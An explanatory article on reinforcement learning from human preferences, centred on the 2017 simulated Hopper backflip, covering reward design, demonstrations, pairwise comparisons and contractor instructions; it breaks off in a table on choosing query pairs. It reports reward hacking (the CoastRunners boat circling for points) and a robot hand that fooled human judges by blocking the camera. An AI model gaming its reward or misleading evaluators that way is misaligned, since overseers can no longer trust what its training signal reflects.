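# Learning from Human Preferences in Reinforcement Learning: The Robot Backflip and the Limits of Human Judgement

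## Three ways to tell a learning machine what to do

In learning from human preferences, people compare examples of a machine's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer. A statistical model learns to predict their choices, and the machine then practises until the model scores its behaviour highly. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. In a well-known early demonstration in 2017, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

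In a robot with a motor at each joint, the control program is called the agent. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation, such as the angles of the joints and how fast they are turning, and responds with an action, which here is one turning force for each motor. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the robot's own body and the floor. The action space is the set of all possible actions. For a robot with three motors, that is every combination of three forces within the motors' limits. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. In modern work, the policy is a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings change during training. Those settings start out random, so at first the robot twitches and falls over.

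Training needs some measure of success, and this is the reward, a number that the agent receives at every time step. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total goes up. In the usual notation, it tries to increase

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over many runs, since chance affects both the robot and its surroundings. The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With γ at 0.99, a point received a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point received now. The formula contains nothing about walking or backflips, so a person can specify what they want from the robot only through r.

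*Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, lists three common ways to tell a learning machine what to do: defining a reward function, providing target trajectories for the machine to imitate, and comparing two trajectories that the machine proposes. A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did over some stretch of time. The paper rates comparison as the least demanding, because the person supplies only a few bits of information. Comparison also takes less skill. Defining a reward function requires writing a formula, and demonstrating requires being able to perform the task through the machine's own controls, while comparing only requires recognising the better result.

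### Writing the reward

Some goals are easy to write as a formula. A short script can check whether a chess king is in checkmate, across millions of games. Household tasks are harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure whether an egg is well scrambled.

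Even a clearly defined goal can make a poor reward. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else is accurate, but a robot that moves at random almost never succeeds, so it gets very little signal to learn from. Designers therefore tend to substitute a denser reward that also gives credit for partial progress. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts usually design these rewards by ad hoc trial and error.

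The standard example of what can go wrong comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at the AI laboratory OpenAI. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they put the game into an internal benchmark. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

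Amodei retold the story in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (July 2017). He called the behaviour reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that the people who set the goal did not want. He said the boat had, in one sense, found the correct solution, since circling earns the most points. The problem is that the behaviour is hard to foresee from the reward, because a small change in the reward can produce a large change in what the agent does. Someone who reads the reward and thinks they understand it may be badly wrong.

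DeepMind (2020), another AI laboratory, gives a more technical explanation. The targets worked as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to the real goal, and this bonus changed which policy was best. A known way to avoid this is to give every situation a fixed score and base the bonus only on the change in score. Under that method, which CoastRunners did not use, a boat that circles back to where it started gains no bonus overall (leaving discounting aside).

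A more careful formula would probably have fixed the boat race, but Amodei was more worried about goals such as holding a good conversation, or working as a personal assistant who makes someone's life easier without passing their private information to their boss. These goals involve so much detail that a programmer who tried to write it all down would take a very long time and probably make a mistake somewhere, while a short formula would leave out most of what matters.

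### Demonstrating the task

The first remedy Clark and Amodei suggested was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would try to finish it too.

A program can use a demonstration in two main ways. In imitation learning, it fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, it searches for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best choice, then trains an agent on that reward.

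Either way, somebody first has to produce the recording. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, note that many robots have too many motors for a simple control interface, and that some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, take an expert to perform. The recording is even harder to make when the robot's body is nothing like a human one. Acting out the movement does not help much, because the teacher and the robot usually have different degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and the robot may be unable to do what the teacher did. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), were interested in swarms of small robots, where the difficulty is more basic because people know what they want from the swarm but usually not what a single robot should do to bring it about. Akrour and colleagues compare this to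 designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony gets a job done.

Relying on demonstrations can also limit an agent's skill. An imitation learner scores best by matching the demonstrator exactly, mistakes included, so a better move counts as an error. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves more room for improvement, since an agent might pursue the inferred goal more competently than the person did. But the standard procedure, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe it in *APRIL* (2012), keeps adjusting the reward until the expert's demonstration outscores every policy the agent has produced so far. Leike, Krueger and colleagues conclude in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an agent following behaviour supplied by the user does not typically perform far above human level.

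### Judging the result

A person who cannot steer a one-legged robot through a backflip can still see whether it has done one. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) argues more generally that an expert who cannot demonstrate a behaviour on a complex robot may still recognise it, or something close to it, and can say which of two attempts is nearer.

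Leike and colleagues base their whole research direction on the assumption that, for many tasks worth solving, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge a counterexample, which is that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as much work as finding it. But they think evaluation becomes the easier task again when the user also wants an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

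They also describe who or what has to work out which actions made a long attempt end well or badly, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Demonstrators have to solve it themselves, because they need to know what to do at each moment to succeed at the end. If the person only judges outcomes, the learning algorithm has to solve it.

The simplest way to use a human judge would be to have them reward the agent directly while it practises. Christiano and colleagues rule this out because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to judge. Instead, they ask the judge a limited number of questions and fit a reward model to the answers. For each question, the judge watches two short video clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. The reward model is a second neural network that predicts the reward at each step, so it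 can score all the behaviour that nobody has time to watch.

### Work before 2017

Most of these ingredients already existed. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts, for instance with a button. The program learns from these signals to predict how much approval each possible action would get in the current situation. It corrects its predictions only when the trainer reacts, because a trainer who does nothing may have stopped paying attention.

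A TAMER agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, as the formula for J(π) does, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already considered where a move will lead. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, report that an agent trained this way on the video game Tetris cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned on their own. The trainers included people with no background in computer science. But a person had to watch the agent as it learned, and in a task with several time steps a second, people cannot react to individual actions. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later.

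Akrour and colleagues replaced scores with rankings. In their 2011 system, a robot demonstrated a policy from beginning to end, the expert ranked the demonstration against earlier ones, and the program updated its estimate of what the expert liked and looked for a better policy to show next. A clustering program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into groups of similar states, and each demonstration was represented by a list u of the fraction of time spent in each group. The program estimated a demonstration's value as a weighted sum, J(u) = w·u, choosing the weights w to fit the expert's rankings. The researchers tested the system on a robot looking for a target in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to move in step. They estimated that an expert could supply between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

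Their 2012 system, APRIL, chose each new demonstration partly by how much the expert's answer was likely to help. With this method, a couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing a course of cancer treatment. *Programming by Feedback* (2014) continued this work and allowed for users whose judgement is limited.

Wilson and colleagues cut the demonstrations down to short trajectories and showed their expert pairs that began from the same state. The trajectories lasted ten time steps in three of the four test problems and a few seconds in the fourth, a bicycle simulator. The researchers argued that short pieces are easier for a person to assess than whole solutions. But in the experiments, a program rather than a person judged the pairs, by comparing each trajectory with a target policy they had designed by hand.

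### What the 2017 paper took over and what it changed

Christiano and five colleagues, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, present their 2017 paper as a scaling-up of this earlier work. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour's group, and that their way of questioning the judge closely follows Wilson's.

The largest change was in the difficulty of the tasks. By their account the Akrour papers dealt with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, whereas they took on simulated robots with dozens, along with Atari video games. A weighted sum of a few quantities could not describe success in such settings, so deep neural networks took over both jobs, as policy and as reward model. This also removed the need for hand-coded features, quantities such as speed or distance that a designer picks in advance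 as likely to matter. (Christiano and colleagues attribute hand-coded features to Akrour's work as well as to Wilson's. That is a little hard on the 2011 robots, whose features came out of the clustering program.)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also showed the judge clips of one to two seconds, whereas Akrour's experts had ranked whole trajectories. The paper estimates that it gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour papers for less than ten times the human time. Wilson had already used short clips, but his method needed a simulator that could restart from any chosen state so that both clips in a pair began in the same state. The 2017 clips generally begin from different states, which makes a judge's preference harder to interpret. The judges were now people, mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task and no knowledge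 of the algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues set themselves four aims for tasks that lack a well-specified reward:

- The method should work where people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.
- People who are not experts should be able to teach the agent.
- It should scale to large problems.
- It should be economical with the judge's time.

The last two conflict, since an agent can need thousands of hours of practice on a large problem, while a contractor has only an afternoon to give feedback. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, which took between fifteen minutes and five hours per task.

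## How a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip

### The robot and its controls

The backflipping robot is the Hopper, a standard test robot in reinforcement learning research, simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version, describes a torso, thigh, lower leg and single foot, connected in sequence by hinges. The simulation is two-dimensional, so the robot can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

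At every time step the agent receives eleven numbers. Five describe the robot's pose: the height of the torso, its tilt, and the angles of the three joints. The other six describe how fast the torso is moving horizontally and vertically, how fast it is turning, and how fast each joint is turning. The agent responds with three numbers between −1 and 1, one torque (turning force) for each joint, with the sign setting the direction. These torques are its only actions, so it has no command for "jump" or "lean back".

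Researchers normally train the Hopper to hop forwards. The standard reward gives a point for each step in which the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed, and subtracts a little for large torques. The standard version also ends the attempt once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, which would stop a backflip soon after it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes removing such endings from all the robotics tasks, because ending an attempt whenever the robot falls gives the agent a hint that falling is bad, and the researchers wanted the judge's answers to be its only guidance.

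To demonstrate a backflip through these controls, a person would have to choose three torques many times a second. At today's default settings, each action lasts 0.008 seconds, which means choosing 375 numbers a second. The clip lengths in the 2017 paper imply a slower rate of 10 to 40 actions a second, depending on the robot, but that is still too fast for anyone to think about each one. The effect of a torque also changes from moment to moment. Straightening the knee lifts the whole robot when the foot is on the ground, but mostly swings the foot in mid-air. People have little relevant experience, because they do not consciously set the forces in their own joints, and they have two legs and a pair of arms to balance with.

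### Could a person steer it anyway?

Christiano and colleagues say that demonstrations are hard to give for a robot with many degrees of freedom and a very non-human body, but they neither measure this difficulty nor cite a measurement. The Hopper has only three motors, so "very non-human" describes it better than "many degrees of freedom" does. There seems to be no published experiment in which people try to make the Hopper or a similar robot backflip by setting raw torques.

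The closest evidence comes from computer animation, and it partly contradicts the claim. Laszlo, van de Panne and Fiume (2000), in *Interactive Control For Physically-Based Animation*, let people steer a simulated desk lamp that hops about on its base. The lamp is a near relative of the Hopper, also flat and with two motorised joints instead of three. The user moved a mouse, and its position on the two axes set a target angle for each of the two joints. A small program then computed the torques:

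torque = k₁(θ* − θ) − k₂ω

Here θ* is the angle the user asks for, θ is the joint's present angle, and ω is the speed at which the joint is turning. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how hard the joint pulls towards the target and how strongly it resists fast movement, so each joint behaves like a spring with a damper. Many people tried it, and after some instruction most could do several of the simpler movements within 10 to 15 minutes.

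The lamp could also do backflips, but they took more patience. In a film on the University of Toronto's *Interactive Control of Physically-Based Animation* page, it does a series of back headsprings ending in a somersault. The performer used about five checkpoints, saved moments to restart from after a mistake. Bodies with more joints were harder to control. For a simulated cat, Laszlo and colleagues slowed the simulation by up to 40 times, and the hardest passages took 10 to 20 attempts. In *Predictive Feedback for Interactive Control of Physics-based Characters*, Laszlo, Neff and Singh (2005) attribute the difficulty to the body having more joints than a mouse or keyboard can control separately, and to many interesting movements happening close to the point of falling over.

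Operators of real humanoid robots also rely on software. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) describes a low-level controller that converts the requested joint positions, speeds or torques into motor commands. Even with such help, controlling every joint is awkward. In *CHILD (Controller for Humanoid Imitation and Live Demonstration)* (2025), researchers steered a humanoid's whole body joint by joint and caught a ball with its feet, but they needed two operators for the four limbs, plus a gantry and another person to hold the robot up. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), a few test subjects found a four-legged robot harder to work with than a self-driving car. A stop command at the wrong moment on a downhill slope could make the robot roll over.

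This suggests that the obstacle to demonstrating a backflip is mainly having to control raw torques. A patient person with a mouse, a spring-like controller and the option to rewind could probably record a Hopper backflip for an imitation learner to copy. But somebody would have to build that interface and practise with it, which the 2017 experiment did not require.

### Nine hundred comparisons

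Christiano and colleagues report that after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to judge, the Hopper could consistently flip backwards, land upright and do it again. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, adds that the agent meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

Amodei gave Wiblin a lower estimate of the human effort, about 30 minutes of clicking. By these two estimates, each answer took roughly two to four seconds. If the clips lasted 1.5 seconds, as in the paper's other robotics experiments, 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of footage, about 1 percent of the 70 hours.

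OpenAI describes the judge's contribution as 900 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a two-way question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A more predictable answer carries less, according to the formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of one of the answers. If the judge would choose the left-hand clip nine times out of ten, the answer is worth about 0.47 bits. So 900 two-way choices supply 900 bits only if every pair was a toss-up, and some pairs must have been easy to call. The ceiling is a rough one, because the judge could also declare a tie or decline to answer, and a question with four possible answers can in principle yield two bits. Even the full 900 bits would only be enough to store about 113 characters of plain text. They did not have to contain instructions for moving the joints, though, because the agent worked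 those out in its 70 hours of practice.

The evidence for the backflip result is thin. The researchers had no true reward to measure the backflip against, so they judged it by eye and published videos. The paper doesn't report a success rate or how many training runs they tried. The videos clearly show a robot doing backflips, but they can't show how reliably another run would learn to do them.

The backflip also provides little evidence about whether untrained people can teach a robot new tricks, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The contractors worked on the standard tasks, such as making the Hopper move to the right. Yet *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, claims that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert can be enough, "including teaching it entirely new complex behaviours", and gives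 the backflip as an example.

Christiano and colleagues taught two other new behaviours in the same way. The Half-Cheetah, another flat simulated robot, normally runs on two legs but learned to move forward on one. That took 800 comparisons and under an hour. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the player normally tries to overtake as many cars as possible, but the agent learned to drive level with them. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, it stayed almost exactly even with the other cars for a substantial part of each game, although changes in the background confused it.

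### The reward OpenAI wrote by hand

Robotics researchers could also have tried to write a backflip reward themselves, and OpenAI's authors did. They spent two hours on it and printed the code at the end of OpenAI's post. Written as a formula, the reward at each time step is

r = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

The terms come straight from the Hopper's observations and actions:

- b is how fast the torso is turning backwards, in radians per second. A full turn is about 6.28 radians.
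- h is the height of the torso in metres.
- p is the sum, over the three joints, of the torque multiplied by the speed at which the joint is turning. It is positive when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, and negative when they brake.
- s is how fast the torso is travelling backwards, in metres per second.

Suppose the torso is 1.5 metres up mid-jump, turning backwards at 5 radians per second and drifting backwards at 1 metre per second. The torques are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the joints are turning at 4, 2 and −2 radians per second. Then p is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.45 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 2.1, and the reward for that step is 5 × 2.1 = 10.5.

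The formula multiplies everything else by backward spin, so a robot that stands still gets no reward, however high its torso is. The terms in the bracket increase the reward for the same spin when the robot is high off the ground and its motors are working hard. The formula has no term for landing or for completed flips. It seems to rely on a robot being unable to spin while lying on the floor, so the robot has to land well enough to jump again if it is to keep getting reward.

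The one-line formula also has a loophole that is easy to overlook. With the torso at standing height, the bracket turns negative if the motors brake hard enough to push p below about −14, which the simulator's limits allow. If the robot is rolling forwards at that moment, b is also negative, so the product is positive and the robot earns points for turning the wrong way. OpenAI's agent evidently did not do this often, since it learned to flip backwards.

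The hand-written reward worked, although OpenAI called the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human feedback. That judgement should not carry much weight, because OpenAI was comparing its own method with an alternative on the basis of two animations. The 2017 paper says it is unclear how anyone would hand-engineer a reward for its new behaviours, but the code in OpenAI's post does this for the backflip. Still, an hour of human comparisons was enough to replace that code, and may have produced a nicer flip.

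The Hopper is also a fairly easy case for a reward designer, because the simulator provides the torso's rotation speed. The Enduro agent saw only screen images. To reward it for staying level with other cars, a programmer would first have to find the cars in the image or extract their positions from the game's memory. Human comparisons probably save more work in Enduro than they do for the backflip.

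### Why a judge need not be a performer

Comparisons work without any skill at the controls because the method splits the problem in two. The judge's answers settle what the goal is, and the agent's practice settles how to reach it. Imagine an early pair of clips in which the robot falls on its face in one and on its back in the other. The judge picks the backward fall. After a number of similar answers, the reward model gives higher scores to backward rotation, and the agent adjusts its torques until it rotates backwards more often. Some of the next clips may then show the foot leaving the ground, and the judge can start choosing those. (The published accounts do not describe the authors' actual choices, so this sequence is only an illustration.)

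The judge has to be able to see what matters. A backflip suits the method very well because all of a flat robot's movement is visible from the side. Christiano and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for large torques from their robotics tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torques. A poor camera angle can also mislead the judge, as when another of OpenAI's robots put its hand between the camera and an object and only seemed to be holding it.

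Some knowledge of the task also helps. The contractors who judged Atari games were told to play each game for five minutes first, though not necessarily well, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. But OpenAI acknowledges that the agent's performance is only as good as the judge's intuition about what looks correct, and people have better intuitions about backflips than about many other tasks.

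Judges must also be able to recognise partial progress. If they could only tell whether a clip contained a complete backflip, nearly all the early comparisons would be ties. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from a robot whose policy was still random. For the backflip, this would mean the judge had to find something to prefer in about 225 pairs of clips of the robot twitching and falling.

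In the ordinary version of Enduro, an agent trained on the game's real score struggled because random driving seldom passes another car and so seldom earns a point. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their preferences did better than the one trained on the score.

Finally, the agent's own trial and error must produce something slightly better for the judge to choose, which is not guaranteed. DeepMimic, a 2018 project in which simulated characters learned acrobatics by imitating recordings of people, shows the risk clearly. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018) explains that a character is unlikely to discover a backflip by chance, because the movement is so sensitive to the take-off and landing. The researchers therefore started many of the practice attempts partway through a recorded flip. When every attempt began on the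 ground, the character never learned to flip and only hopped backwards.

Christiano and colleagues do not mention giving the Hopper any such head start. Its simpler body may have made a flip easier to find, and the human judge may also have helped. DeepMimic's characters trained on a fixed reward function, so once a backward hop earned a reasonable score, nothing changed to discourage it. A human judge who has seen a hundred backward hops can start to prefer the ones with slightly more rotation. Similarly, Amodei told Wiblin that as training goes on, the person sees increasingly similar examples, and the reward model learns finer distinctions from the person's answers. This is a plausible explanation for the Hopper's success, but neither project tested it.

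### Other routes to a backflip

OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on their formula, a task that would probably take much less time now. Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems from 2023, use a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write computer code. Given a description of the task and the simulator's variables, the model writes a reward function for training an agent, and it can then revise the function using the training results. This makes a coded reward function a stronger alternative to learning from human preferences than it was in 2017, at least for robots like the Hopper, whose simulators report everything the formula needs. The systems help less with qualities such as elegance, which are easier to recognise in a video than to describe.

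DeepMimic more directly challenges the idea that a backflip is hard to demonstrate. It started from a motion-capture recording, which is made by tracking a person's movements with cameras or sensors. The recording contains a sequence of poses but no torques. At each time step, the agent earned more reward the closer the character's pose was to the recorded one, and it learned the torques through reinforcement learning. A single recording of a backflip was enough. The demonstrator therefore needs to be able to do a backflip, or find someone who can, but never has to control the character.

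Besides starting practice attempts mid-flip, the researchers had to end each one as soon as the character fell over. Otherwise, it spent most of its time struggling on the ground and learned to fall down and mime the backflip from there.

DeepMimic coped with some differences in build between the person recorded and the character being trained. A simulated version of Atlas, a humanoid robot with proportions and weight unlike a person's, learned a backflip from human motion capture. Such recordings seem less useful for a body with one leg, but an animator could presumably draw a series of key poses for the Hopper to imitate, as an artist did by hand for a simulated Tyrannosaurus. This takes an animator's skill, and the robot must be physically able to move through the poses. It also fixes the style of the flip in advance, whereas a human judge can wait to see what the robot does.

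Only one of these alternatives was compared directly with human preferences on the Hopper, and it combines a video with a human judge. In *Learning Behaviors from a Single Video Demonstration Using Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) showed people a 0.3-second piece of a backflip video beside a piece of the robot's attempt and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions became the reward. The researchers also trained one agent on preferences between clips and another on OpenAI's hand-written reward formula. They then scored all three agents with that formula and counted their flips in eight seconds.

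| Training method | Human answers | Highest score on the hand-written reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | none | 19,860 | 2 |
| Preferences between clips | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| One video plus similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that their method performs significantly better than human preferences for the same amount of feedback, but the table shows only one flip against two, which is weak evidence for that. The preference-trained agent also had only 350 comparisons, well under half of the 900 in the original run. That is not necessarily too few, since *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported a double backflip from 300 human answers.

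The agent trained on the hand-written reward scored almost six times as much on it as the video-trained agent, although both did the same number of flips. The score evidently depends heavily on things other than completing backflips, such as how fast and how high the robot spins, so it is a poor way to rank agents that weren't trained to maximise it.

The demonstration video in this test was also a recording of the agent trained on the hand-written reward, so the test still required someone to write a backflip reward first. A second experiment avoided this by using a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. The Hopper learned a flip from that as well, with 365 ratings. Gandhi and colleagues found these ratings harder to give because a person and a one-legged robot move so differently that it is unclear which poses should count as matching, a problem people don't have when they compare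 two clips of the same robot.

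## Asking a person to compare two clips

In the 2017 experiments, a judge saw two short clips side by side, with four buttons underneath. A screenshot published by Leike and colleagues shows the buttons labelled "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". Judges could also answer with the arrow keys. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average comparison.

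The program stored each answer as a triple (σ₁, σ₂, μ). The left clip σ₁ and the right clip σ₂ are sequences of observations and actions, and μ is a pair of weights, summing to one, that records the person's preference between them.

| Answer | What the program stores as μ |
|---|---|
| Left is better | (1, 0) |
| Right is better | (0, 1) |
| It's a tie | (½, ½) |
| Can't tell | nothing; it discards the pair |

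A tie counts as evidence that the two clips deserve about the same reward, while a "can't tell" answer is discarded. A confused judge who clicks "tie" therefore adds a false claim to the data. In the Atari games, the program kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that the reward model would give enough weight to the agent's recent behaviour. A run with 5,500 comparisons had dropped its first 2,500 by the end.

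### The contractors' instructions

The researchers told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to decide only on "events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari, they explained that it did not matter if one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. Contractors were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead at the start, but as definitely bad if the clip might contain even one frame of the death.

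Judging only what happens in the clips suits the method because the reward model predicts a judge's choice from the two clips alone. If judges gave credit for something that happened earlier, the model would assign that credit to whatever was on screen. Judges also don't have to guess what comes next. A crouch before a jump may look worse than standing still, but the agent's training counts later rewards, so the agent can still learn that crouching leads to more reward. Knox and Stone's trainers, by contrast, had to consider later effects themselves.

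Each task then had its own short description. For the ordinary Hopper task, contractors were told to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and to treat moving left as worse than not moving. If the two clips were roughly equal on this, they were to prefer the one with the higher centre. This is almost a reward function in English, and a programmer with access to the robot's position could turn it into code in minutes. The researchers had already decided which movement was good, and the contractors' job was to recognise it in the clips.

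Some descriptions were more detailed. In the Reacher task, a robot arm must move a green dot on the arm close to a red one. The researchers told contractors that being near for part of the clip and far for the rest was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A reward that subtracted the distance at each step would rate those two clips equally if their average distances were the same, so the description adds a preference for steadiness.

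The wording of the instructions could also affect the results. For the Ant, a four-legged robot, the researchers told judges to look first at whether it was standing upright. The agent trained on the judges' answers did significantly better than the one trained by a scripted judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instruction about standing upright, so some of the credit belongs to the expert who wrote it. The true reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

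The standard tasks mostly show that people can apply a stated goal to a video. They are weaker evidence about goals that nobody has put into words. The backflip would be a better test of that, but the researchers judged it themselves and published no instructions for it. (The contractors' instructions do include an entry for driving level with other cars in Enduro, although the paper says its authors judged that behaviour too.)

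People don't always judge a clip by the formula that defines the goal. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true total reward printed above it, to help with ambiguous pairs. In one kind of comparison, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward, because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route. Since the volunteers could see the rewards, the study is a poor guide to how people judge unaided, but their preference for the lower-reward clips is more striking.

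### Comparisons or scores

The researchers asked people to compare two clips rather than score one at a time, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robotics tasks and the new behaviours. They report this from experience and give no measurements. The claim is plausible because a person scoring hundreds of clips has to keep the same standard throughout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that a judge giving a rating has to rely on a baseline in their head, while a judge comparing clips can use the other clip as the baseline.

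"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports a test of whether the reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores. A scripted judge supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores contain all the information in a comparison and more.

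The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the rewards. Suppose that clips of a beginner earn about 5 points and clips of a skilled agent about 500. Predicting 480 for a clip worth 500 adds 400 to the squared error, while predicting 6 for a clip worth 4 adds only 4. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on the large numbers, even though a beginner needs to know which of two poor attempts is better. In Atari, the program reduced every reward to its sign, which removed most of this problem. Comparisons and scores still performed differently there, but neither was consistently better across games.

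No person gave a score in this test, so it supports only half of the case for comparisons. Evidence from people is more mixed. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had people rate single clips on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". They object that a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is, and that a judge who sees two terrible clips can't say that both are terrible. Their 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding and less frustrating. But each comparison involves two clips, so people got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute.

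Comparisons may not be easier, and even an easy answer may be inconsistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a test of consistency that used answers written by language models instead of robot clips. People scored the answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs. In 58 percent of 500 pairs, the two sets of scores ranked the answers differently. The suggested reason is that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. The result doesn't show which set was right, but it shows that the form of the question can change the preference researchers record.

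*Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a crowdsourcing study, offers some support for comparisons. Participants judged a set of items by comparing pairs, giving stars and assigning free numerical scores. They clearly preferred the ranking from their own comparisons, but it took them the longest to produce, because comparing every pair among N items takes N(N − 1)/2 answers, or 45 for ten items.

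Comparisons were a reasonable choice in 2017, especially since the reward model handled exact scores badly in robotics. But the claim that people find comparisons easier is less well supported than its popularity suggests. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes it only as an assumption.

### The length of a clip

The robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot, and the Atari clips lasted about 1.7 seconds. To test whether clips helped, Christiano and colleagues also trained robotics agents on comparisons of single time steps. These agents did much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Still images also have a drawback for a human judge, because they don't show which way an upside-down Hopper is turning.

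Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. One likely reason for the drop per frame is that a judge gives a single answer however long the clip is, so it is less clear which moment in a longer clip led to the preference. Neighbouring frames also tend to look alike.

The best clip length depends on how long people take to judge. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so a few more frames added little time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip in that proportional range, because a shorter one would give people less to judge for nearly the same effort, and the extra time spent on a longer one would be better spent comparing a new pair.

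Clips also reduce ties. In many Atari games points are rare, so two single frames would usually both be worth no points. With clips, ties never made up a large majority of the scripted judge's answers. But a second or two can still be too short for a person to judge. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, and the researchers suspect the short clips were confusing.

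Short clips of a long task can be hard to compare because they may show different stages, such as a robot reaching for a plate in one and putting down a cup in the other. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, therefore show judges whole recordings of tasks such as laying a table. Short clips work better for a backflipping robot because it repeats the same movement.

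### Choosing which pairs to show

The program has to choose which pairs of clips of the agent's behavior to show the judge. The 2017 system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the judge's answers so far. It then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the judge's choice, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

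Here is an invented example. The numbers are each model's estimate of the probability that the judge will prefer the left-hand clip.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

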